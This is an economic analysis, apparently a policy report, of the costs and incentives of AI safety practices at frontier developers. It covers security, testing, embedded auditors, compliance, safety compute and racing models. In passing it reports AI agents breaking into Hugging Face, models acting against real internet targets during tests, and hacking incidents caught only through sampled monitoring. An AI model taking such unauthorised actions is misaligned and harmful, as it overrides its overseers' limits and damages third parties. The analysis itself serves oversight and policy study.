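### OpenAI's requirements for Astra

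On 7 August, OpenAI announced new security requirements for Astra: isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and extra monitoring. It paused internal work involving Astra that didn't yet meet them. Later that month, OpenAI reported that "a significant number of workloads" were still paused while it moved them to more secure systems. The strictest requirements also applied to cybersecurity work with other models.

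OpenAI didn't disclose how much computing capacity this work would have used. If 100 megawatts had stood idle from 7 August to 1 September, the cost would have been roughly $35 million to $55 million. The actual cost could be much lower if OpenAI used the chips for other projects. It also overlaps with the cost of the company's training pauses, so adding the two would count some of the same costs twice. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

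### How much of the bill belongs to safety

A developer with no interest in safety would still pay for a good deal of security. Anthropic, for example, reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems containing model weights or customer data. Any software company would want to protect customer data, and this measure necessarily protects both. Blocking outbound traffic by default also makes it harder to steal weights or trade secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that the techniques behind better models can bring large commercial advantages, so a developer has commercial reasons to keep them secret.

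To separate safety costs from business costs, it is better to ask which measures the developer would have bought for profit alone than to count ordinary data-centre standards as business and everything specific to AI as safety. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that ordinary standards are still the basis of security but have gaps around AI, such as the theft of weights and sabotage of training runs. Counting every measure that fills these gaps as safety would exaggerate the cost of safety, because a stolen model is also a commercial loss.

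Suppose the theft of its weights would cost Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier, $2 billion in profit. Larkfield considers two security upgrades.

| | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First upgrade | $60m | Falls from 5% to 1% | $80m |
| Second upgrade | $100m | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $10m |

Larkfield would buy the first upgrade even if it cared only about profit, so that upgrade doesn't count as a cost of safety. It would buy the second only to protect the public. The gross cost of safety is therefore $100 million of the $160 million Larkfield spends on security, and the net cost is $90 million.

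Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of its security work it would have done anyway, but readers can recalculate the estimate for the 150 engineers by assuming different shares.

| Ordinary share | Additional pay, yearly rate | Additional cost including lost product work, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $12m to $30m | $40m to $160m |
| 50% | $30m to $75m | $100m to $395m |
| 20% | $48m to $120m | $160m to $630m |

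An ordinary software company would probably have done more than half of this work anyway. Two of the three aims were reliability and privacy, which customers pay for. Anthropic also cited its growing use of AI agents and its rapidly expanding infrastructure, which would concern any software company. Its other reason was that Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. But a company concerned only with profit might have spread the same work over a year and kept developing new features. If so, safety accounts for a larger share of the lost product work than of the engineers' pay.

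The ordinary share should be smaller at SL4 and SL5. Most of Anthropic's sales come from recent models, so a stolen model may lose much of its commercial value within a year but remain just as useful for a cyberattack. A developer concerned only with sales would have little reason to keep paying for the strongest protection of an older model. It would have much more reason if its models did most of its research, because a thief could use the stolen models to build their successors.

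## Testing, staff and research compute

Before a frontier developer releases a model, it tests the model for dangerous capabilities, pays people to attack the safeguards, lets outsiders check some of the work, writes up the results and asks senior staff to approve the release. Developers rarely disclose what these steps cost. Based on the staff hours and computing they do disclose, the steps seem to cost several million dollars per release, far less than developers appear to spend on safety research.

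### What a release requires

The table below assumes that people cost $200 an hour. It prices AI agents at $22.50 an hour, based on a safety research project at Anthropic in which agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

| Step | Published quantity | Further assumption | Estimated cost |
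|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | One hacking challenge, run 122 times in four days | Ten hours per run | $27,000 |
| Attacks on classifiers | 1,700 hours | None | $340,000 |
| Attack on internal monitoring | One person for three weeks | 40 hours a week | $24,000 |
| Risk report | 186 pages | 10 to 40 hours per page | $0.4m to $1.5m |
| Approval | None | The release waits one day | $4m |

All five estimates count as guessed. The hacking challenge, the three weeks and the page count come from a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The daily cost of delay comes from the earlier example of Larkfield, a hypothetical developer for which a two-week delay cost $56 million.

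Developers run many capability tests, and two hundred challenges of this size would cost about $5.5 million. Tests can also cause accidents. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the hacking challenge on models with their safeguards removed, and in ten of the 122 runs a model took action against real targets on the internet. Investigating such an accident could easily cost a developer more than the test itself.

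The risk report covered February to July and several models, so only part of its cost should count toward any single release. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report described events only up to 15 July, about a month before publication. That month delays a release only if the developer waits for the document. Similarly, four weeks of tests don't delay a release if engineers are still finishing the product. But two extra days at the end cost Larkfield $8 million, more than all the tests together.

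Cheap evidence can also be weak. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how staff used the model, whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. Surveying 500 employees for an hour each would cost only $100,000 at the rate above, although METR also doubts that people answer such questions accurately. The review came out in May, too late to delay any decisions Anthropic made in February.

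Part of the evidence for a release comes from watching how models behave inside the company. Anthropic's automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At four hours per case, the human reviews would cost about $2 million a year. Anthropic saves computing by checking only a sample of some traffic. For one category it sampled 0.2 per cent. All the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating happened in that category, according to the commentary on the risk report. Checking all the traffic in that category would take 500 times as much computing.

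### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a developer can see how the developer trained a model and what went wrong during training. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams in October 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

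If each evaluator costs between $300,000 and $600,000 a year, METR's team costs $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year and Apollo's four months cost $0.6 million to $1.2 million. The developer may not pay any of this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation but was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Donors would then cover the cost of those pilots, and it would not appear in the developer's accounts.

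Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. That sum covers AI safety in general, so it isn't the price of an audit. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A firm that had to give up such business would probably charge more.

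Evaluators also take up employees' time. If each of the six needed one Anthropic employee to find documents, answer questions and set up tests, and each employee was paid $1 million a year, their pay would total about $6 million a year. The work they would otherwise have done could be worth more. thezvi calculates that Anthropic had $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the year to September, which would value six employees' work at about $40 million a year. That is far too high for most jobs, because revenue wouldn't fall by $6.6 million if one more employee were busy helping an evaluator.

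Giving auditors access to confidential systems also takes staff time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors see model internals, training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and that they interview staff. It suggests showing the most sensitive material on site, to only some of the auditors, under strict non-disclosure agreements. The developer's staff then have to supervise the visits and read the reports before publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, and Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows removal on fewer grounds, mainly customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, so it should need less checking.

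A leak would cost much more than the supervision, but it is unlikely. If giving six more people access added a one in a thousand chance each year of a leak costing Larkfield $2 billion, the expected loss would be $2 million a year. But strict secrecy may lead employees to stop talking to the evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

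Six people may be far too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team of that size would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners. METR's experience partly supports him. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, several METR staff spent months on the single question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

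A team of sixty would cost $18 million to $36 million a year, plus up to $60 million of employees' time. With the full $60 million, the total would be $78 million to $96 million, or 0.11 to 0.14 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Even that might not buy the strictest kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and think the top two, at which auditors take much less on trust, are not yet feasible.

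### What laws add to the bill

Most official estimates of compliance costs cover companies other than frontier developers. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It assumed the system itself cost about €170,000. Negotiators later added the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, so these figures can't be applied to a model like Fable.

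In 2025, the economist Will Rinehart asked several language models to estimate how many hours of paperwork New York's RAISE Act would require of a developer. Their estimates for the first year ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours, or $200,000 to $600,000 at $200 an hour. Estimates from language models are weak evidence, and New York later amended the law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. Neither SB 53 nor Illinois's SB 315 appears to have an official estimate of what a developer would spend.

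The table uses invented staffing levels instead. Its last column applies the same cost to a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which SB 53 imposes its most extensive requirements.

| Assumed yearly work | Cost | Share of $68bn revenue | Share of $500m revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 hours of paperwork | $0.6m | under 0.001% | 0.12% |
| Ten full-time compliance staff at $500,000 | $5m | 0.007% | 1% |
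| The same staff, plus six embedded auditors and six employees to help them | about $14m | 0.02% | 2.8% |

None of these amounts would noticeably affect Anthropic's prices, though the smaller developer would notice the last one. The table also counts work that developers already do. Anthropic published a safety framework long before SB 53, so the law's extra cost to Anthropic is lower than the table indicates. If a law also made Larkfield wait two weeks for an auditor's approval, the delay would cost four times as much as the whole bottom row.

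### The 6 per cent figure

Safety research costs more than testing or paperwork because it needs some of the same chips as training new models. Anthropic put safety's share of its compute for AI research and development at about 6 per cent, based on a sample week from 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work. Alignment research tries to make models act as their developers intend, and interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside them.

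The denominator excludes the compute used to serve customers, so it presumably excludes the classifiers that screen their requests. No measure of compute includes salaries, building security or outside evaluators' fees.

For research in which AI agents did the work, safety's share was about 12 per cent. If this work was part of the total, simple arithmetic limits how large a part it can have been:

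0.12 × AI-driven share ≤ 0.06

AI-driven work can't have used more than about half of the research compute. If it used a quarter, safety work made up 4 per cent of the rest. The higher safety share for AI-driven work may mean that agents are well suited to safety research, or only that the largest training runs, which are mostly capability work, weren't counted as AI-driven.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic describes both percentages as conservative and says that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. The agents' project, for example, needed little computing. Two human researchers spent a week on the same problem. At $1 million a year each, their pay for that week would be about $38,000, twice the cost of the agents' compute. If a tenth of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees worked on safety at that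 rate, their pay would total about $530 million a year, but the company hasn't published the real share.

A single week could also be unusual. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute and a training run using 40 ends, safety's share rises from 6 to 10 per cent (6 ÷ 60) until the next run begins, even though the amount of safety work hasn't changed. In the months before July, Anthropic also moved researchers from training to safeguards and security. It launched Opus 5 around July, so tests for that release may have raised the share. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the figure for every week of the year.

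### From 6 per cent to dollars

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is $356 million, or about $710 million a year, though the figure varies a good deal with the definition used.

| What the 6 per cent applies to | Compute over six months | Safety compute |
|---|---|---|
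| Training, research and internal use | $5.93bn | $356m |
| The same, if a fifth was ordinary office use | $4.74bn | $285m |
| Everything except paying customers | $6.57bn | $394m |
| All compute | $8.95bn | $537m |
| Training, research and internal use at third-quarter spending | about $13.1bn | about $780m |

The first row best matches Anthropic's definition. The third uses Gan's calculation, from Anthropic's accounts, that at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers. That share includes free access to Claude, which isn't research. The fourth row is too high unless safety made up the same share of computing for customers as of research computing.

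A good reason to use the last row is that the sample week fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic's total compute cost about $760 million a week. If two-thirds of that went to research, safety compute cost $30 million in the sample week, compared with $14 million a week at the average price of the first half. But part of the increase in cost came from the high price of short-term capacity, which Anthropic may have rented to serve customers.

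The $356 million is 2.2 per cent of first-half revenue and about fifteen times the estimated cost of running the classifiers in the same period. The figure is inferred for the sample week and guessed for the half-year, because no data are known for any other week.

The burden looks different when measured in lost research time. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, moving the whole 6 per cent to capability research would speed it up by about 3 per cent (√(100 ÷ 94) = 1.03). A year's progress would arrive 11 days sooner. That difference is small compared with the few months separating rival developers, but it would recur every year. The estimate also excludes the effect of safety researchers switching to capability work.

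### What counts as safety work

Stopping a model from cheating on its training tasks makes it safer and also more useful to a customer who wants working code. If half of the $356 million would have been worth spending for the product alone, safety cost $178 million. A developer can label such work as safety to look careful, or as product development to look efficient, without reallocating any compute.

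Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every workload with its chip-hours and purpose, so that auditors can check the published shares. They argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. They aim to verify large changes, such as a cut in capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. An error of 6 points would hardly matter for that purpose, but it would be as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

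In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. That wording tied the pledge to a fixed amount of compute. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 level would have been 10 per cent of the total in 2024 and 2.5 per cent in 2026.

OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The pledged 20 per cent therefore shouldn't be counted as a cost to OpenAI.

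Anthropic's 6 per cent is not directly comparable with the 20 per cent OpenAI once planned. Anthropic's figure is a share of its research compute in 2026, equivalent to about 4 per cent of all its compute, and covers many kinds of safety work. OpenAI's was a share of all the compute it had secured by 2023, for one research problem. Gan also cites Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research compute would have been about $2 billion in six months.

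Outsiders had no published figures to track OpenAI's pledge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measures such as its compute allocation, which would let someone other than Anthropic decide what counts towards the 6 per cent.

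## Revenue gained and losses avoided

The gross cost of a safety practice overstates the burden on the developer if the practice also wins customers or prevents losses. A rival that skips the practice saves the gross cost, but it gives up those customers and is more likely to pay for an accident. Net cost corrects for this. With added sales counted as profit, it is:

net cost = gross cost − profit on added revenue − fall in expected losses

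The expected loss is the chance of an incident in a given year multiplied by what the incident would cost the developer.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier, starts monitoring its AI agents at a gross cost of $50 million a year. The monitoring reassures some buyers, who spend an extra $20 million, which yields $14 million of profit at a margin of 70 per cent. It also cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 4 to 1 per cent. If the accident would cost Larkfield $1.5 billion, the net cost is:

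$50m − $14m − (0.03 × $1,500m) = −$9 million

Larkfield is $9 million a year better off with the monitoring. Without the extra sales, it would be $5 million worse off.

The answer also depends on how likely the accident was to begin with. The table assumes that monitoring always prevents three-quarters of accidents.

| Yearly chance without monitoring | Yearly chance with monitoring | Expected loss avoided | Net cost |
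|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | $90m | −$54m |
| 4% | 1% | $45m | −$9m |
| 3.2% | 0.8% | $36m | $0 |
| 1% | 0.25% | $11m | $25m |

Monitoring loses money when the original risk is below 3.2 per cent a year. Nobody can reliably tell a 3 per cent risk from a 4 per cent one for an accident that has happened once or never, so two honest managers could disagree about whether monitoring makes or loses money.

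EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the company warned tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, or $1.4 billion to $2.0 billion of profit at a margin of 85 per cent. If Anthropic lost all of this profit and the restrictions made a disaster 5 percentage points less likely, the disaster would have to cost Anthropic at least $28 billion to $40 billion for the restrictions to pay for themselves. The real loss is probably much smaller, because some of these customers would stop the forbidden use and keep paying for the rest. Some violations may also have had little to do with serious harm.

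### What the Hugging Face breach cost OpenAI

The size of the loss is as uncertain as its probability. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects accidents to hurt developers through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security spending, slower releases and lost trust among business customers, but gives no amounts.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the most useful case so far. The table gives a rough tally of what it cost OpenAI.

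| Consequence | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Experts' estimate of the computing used | $4m to $15m |
| Two-week training pause | Assumes 100 megawatts of idle chips | $20m to $30m |
| Official inquiries | Assumes ten staff for six months, at $1m each a year | $5m |
| Lost customers | No published figure | Unknown |

The first three rows total about $30 million to $50 million, roughly 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time. This total is guessed, and it excludes the cost of delayed research, the new security measures and any compensation to Hugging Face, for which there appears to be no public figure.

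The inquiries could become more expensive if they lead to penalties or new rules. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The cost of that investigation shouldn't be attributed to the breach.

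There is little sign that OpenAI lost business. Its annualised revenue was above $40 billion in mid-August, and at the end of September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. If many customers had left OpenAI, Anthropic would have been an obvious place to go, but thezvi wrote that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models that summer, so worried customers may not have considered it safer.

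Growth this fast could easily hide a moderate loss. If the breach had cost OpenAI 1 per cent of its revenue, the company would have lost $400 million of sales a year, far more than everything in the table, but its total revenue would still have risen steeply. Later losses would also be hard to attribute to the breach. Wang and Soni of Reuters mention a report that an OpenAI model had breached Australia's health-system database, so a customer who left in the autumn may have had several incidents in mind.

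If Larkfield's accident cost only $50 million, monitoring would reduce its expected loss by $1.5 million a year, and the net cost would be about $34 million. Monitoring therefore makes commercial sense only if accidents would be much worse for the developer than the Hugging Face breach appears to have been, or if customers would leave for good.

### The limits of insurance

Insurance could replace a rare and enormous loss with a yearly premium. If an insurer charged Larkfield $60 million a year to cover the accident, but only $20 million if Larkfield monitored its agents, monitoring would save $40 million a year in premiums, whether or not an accident happened. Larkfield's managers could compare that saving with the cost of monitoring without estimating the risk themselves.

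Anthropic told investors that the market for AI insurance is still new and that it might not find such cover on reasonable terms, or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026). It also warned that losses from a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

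A developer without insurance pays for its own accidents, which should give it more reason to prevent them. Insurance can weaken this incentive if the insurer charges careful and careless developers the same price. But without premiums that reward particular safeguards, a developer can only estimate the benefit of a safeguard whose cost it records in its accounts every quarter.

### Customers gained after the Pentagon dispute

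Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is the safety practice most likely to have attracted customers, because it received so much publicity. The company says in its prospectus that keeping the limits cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). No one appears to have published a count of any customers it gained.

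The Indian Express reported that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. But Anthropic credited its growth to demand for its models, wider business adoption and products such as Claude Code, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Its revenue was also growing very fast before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in late February.

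The dispute could still have brought Anthropic enough new revenue to replace the Pentagon contracts, which were worth more than $150 million a year. About 250 of Anthropic's customers spend at least $10 million each, and fifteen more of that size would be enough. Outsiders couldn't pick out fifteen such customers in the sales figures, and even Anthropic might not know why they came.

A surge in app downloads would be weak evidence of lasting sales. Suppose publicity brings two million extra downloads and 3 per cent of the new users subscribe at $20 a month. If two-thirds of those 60,000 subscribers leave after a month and the rest stay for a year, they bring in $5.6 million, less than 4 per cent of the value of the Pentagon contracts.

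- 40,000 × $20 = $0.8 million
- 20,000 × $240 = $4.8 million

The downloads would be worth more if users persuaded their employers to buy Claude. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that individual users "seed adoption" in their organisations, though Anthropic had a reason to present its consumer app to investors as a source of business sales. If one in 200 of the lasting subscribers brought in an employer that spent $1 million a year, those employers would add $100 million a year. The one-in-200 rate is invented, but Anthropic could check how much business the new users brought in by comparing sales that came through people who signed up just after the dispute with sales that came through those who signed up just before it.

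### What business buyers want

Amodei has argued that safety helps sell Claude because businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He was describing his own product, but the claim is plausible for some kinds of safety, such as preventing agents from acting without permission.

Buyers can also put such preferences into contracts. Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, recommended in June that its clients write explicit AI, data and safety obligations into contracts with software suppliers that use Fable 5. It also told them to require precise details of the models and guardrails in any AI security product they buy. A supplier that has to meet those terms may prefer a developer that can document its safeguards. But these recommendations aren't evidence of how many buyers followed them or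 paid more as a result.

Buyers are less keen on practices that mainly protect other people. A hospital gains little when a classifier stops a stranger from designing a pathogen, but it loses time when the classifier blocks a doctor's harmless question. Engadget noted that businesses disliked even the 30-day data retention rule, which could help protect customers from stolen keys.

Anthropic told investors that it believes building "reliable, trustworthy, and secure AI systems" is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it", according to Wang and Soni. It also called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and warned that their returns were unclear. These statements are compatible, because a company can expect a reward without being sure of one. The belief is more credible for reliability and security, which customers can observe and compare, than for preventing a catastrophe,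 which most customers would never connect with their choice of supplier.

### Harm that never reaches the accounts

Some benefits of safety go to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus covers harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. His examples of harms missing from the prospectus include a fraud algorithm wrongly flagging a person in the Netherlands and a Polish doctor losing skills by relying on an algorithm.

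These examples cover many kinds of AI, so they don't measure the harm that frontier developers cause, but they illustrate how a loss can stay with whoever suffers it. The same probably happened on a small scale in the Hugging Face breach. Unless OpenAI compensated it, Hugging Face had to pay for its own investigation and repairs.

Chakravorti argues that some of these costs could eventually fall on shareholders. Courts can make a developer pay damages, and a government can tax or restrict it. But a developer can't pay more than it has. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion soon after its listing, so if it caused a disaster that did $5 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least $3.6 trillion of the loss even if the company lost everything.

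Anthropic's legal duty to weigh the interests of the people it affects may influence its decisions, but it doesn't make harm to outsiders an expense for the company. Anthropic must also report periodically on how it has served those people, and Chakravorti notes that its reports describe effort rather than results.

Suppose the risk of Larkfield's accident is only 1 per cent a year, so that monitoring has a net cost of $25 million. If the accident would also do $6 billion of damage that Larkfield never pays for, monitoring saves outsiders an expected $45 million a year (0.0075 × $6 billion). Monitoring would then make everyone together $20 million better off, but Larkfield would make $25 million more profit without it.

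## Why cost might or might not decide adoption

A developer that considered only its own profit would drop the monitoring in the last example. Competition adds to this pressure when a rival gains some of what a careful developer gives up. People disagree about how much that pressure determines which practices developers adopt.

### A race between two developers

In the simplest racing model, a developer divides its resources between safety and performance. More performance raises the developer's chance of winning the market, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would leave nothing to win.

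Suppose Larkfield and a rival, Millbrook, each have 100 units of resources and compete for a prize of $100 billion. A careless developer spends 10 units on safety and 90 on performance, and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A careful developer spends 30 on safety and 70 on performance, and has a 5 per cent chance. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total units spent on performance, so a careful Larkfield has a 44 per cent chance of beating a careless Millbrook (70 ÷ 160).

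expected payoff = prize × chance of winning × chance that neither causes a disaster

| | Millbrook careful | Millbrook careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield careful** | $45.1bn each | Larkfield $37.4bn, Millbrook $48.1bn |
| **Larkfield careless** | Larkfield $48.1bn, Millbrook $37.4bn | $40.5bn each |

Larkfield and Millbrook each earn more by being careless, whatever the other does. So both are careless and earn $40.5 billion each, although they would earn $45.1 billion each if both were careful.

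The trap would disappear if the same protection took 12 units instead of 30. A developer that became careless would then expect only $43.2 billion, so both would stay careful without any agreement. With these numbers, developers adopt the practice if it reduces their performance by less than about a tenth. Anything that reduces this loss, such as limiting demanding safeguards to risky actions, could therefore lead developers to adopt the practice without any change in their goals.

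Both developers would also be careful, even at the original price, if a disaster cost each of them more than about $69 billion on top of the lost prize. If that added loss were between about $63 billion and $69 billion, each would be careful only if it expected the other to be.

### The price of compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers choose how much compute to buy and asked how its price affects safety. Their model has two production formulas:

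performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly results respond to extra compute. θ (theta) is the safety tax, the rate at which better performance makes a system harder to keep safe. It can be negative if customers want both performance and safety, as with self-driving cars, which nobody would buy unless they were safe.

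When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster doubles both kinds of compute. Its odds worsen to 6.4 to 1 if θ is 2, because the danger grows faster than the protection, but improve to 12.7 to 1 if θ is zero.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. But a modest subsidy can backfire, because safety can be especially poor when one developer is slightly ahead and the other may cut safety to catch up, according to Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. The model therefore suggests that a developer with a large lead will accept expensive safety practices, while closely matched developers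 will resist them.

These findings come from solving the model numerically at many settings, not from a proof. In the model, the loser also gets nothing, but a 44 per cent chance of the whole market is worth as much on average as 44 per cent of the market. A more serious simplification is that developers choose only once, while real developers can watch their rivals and change course.

### Taking compute from customers or research

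Gan's allocation model compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research.

In the model's main scenario, the most dangerous period of AI development lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Raising safety's share from 5 to about 15 per cent by cutting services to customers by 11.5 per cent lowers that chance to 58 per cent. Taking a similar amount from capability research instead lowers it to 55 per cent but delays the end of the period by about five weeks.

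Whether it is better to take safety compute from customers or from research depends on who can use the research compute once the period ends. If customers could then use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute, they would lose so much from a delay that it is better to take the safety compute from them now. Otherwise, research should contribute too. If research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, it is the better source in either case. Gan thinks Anthropic's accounts suggest that this applies to Anthropic, although the 73 per cent of its compute spending that does not serve paying customers is not all research.

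The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results are illustrations and not forecasts. In the model, a regulator chooses the split for a single developer, and rivals appear only as a 12-month limit on delay. The model counts a five-week delay as lost service to customers, but a real developer would also worry about losing its lead.

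*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three rival developers that each choose how fast to advance. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by 0.083. Under a rule that set one pace for all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and a little comes from each developer ignoring the harm it does to the other two. But Gan set the strength of the contest to make the developers put half their compute into research, so the model can't show that real developers race this hard.

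The model is more informative about acting alone. If one of the three developers slowed to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three slowed. By the model's formulas, slowing alone would cut that developer's chance of winning from a third to about 1 per cent.

In the model, safety work can also speed up the race by making speed less dangerous. When Gan raised every developer's safety share to 25 per cent, the developers raised research to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers. No real company would go that far. The developers in the model do because their payoffs don't include income from customers.

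### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can either race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety knowledge.

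- Permanent pacing can't last if the risk is below (1 − g) × (α − β).
- Permanent racing can't last if the risk is above (1 − g) × α.
- Between these levels, either can last.

g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α measures how much a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β measures how much that profit shrinks with its rival's progress. (This α is unrelated to the one in the compute-price model.) If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. With a risk of 0.9, for example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced. If the rival would pace too, both would do better by pacing.

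Two industries with identical costs could therefore behave differently because their firms expect different things of each other. Within the middle range, cost alone can't predict adoption.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide new models for six months and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that exceeds a shared pace gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the time a model stays hidden.

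Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In Tan's model, the first player to deploy a decisive system wins nearly the whole prize, and a disaster hurts both players whoever causes it. Each player assumes that its rival will deploy anyway, so it expects the same harm from a disaster whether it waits or deploys, and even very large harm deters neither player. Tan's remedies are to make the player that deploys unsafely pay for the damage, or to share the prize.

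Most safety practices don't involve a single irreversible choice of this kind. Developers can reconsider a classifier or a testing rule with every release, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits these practices better.

### How developers choose

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two kinds of developer. The first shares safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. This developer adopts whatever gives the most safety for each unit of usefulness lost, where usefulness means whatever else it wants, such as speed or revenue.

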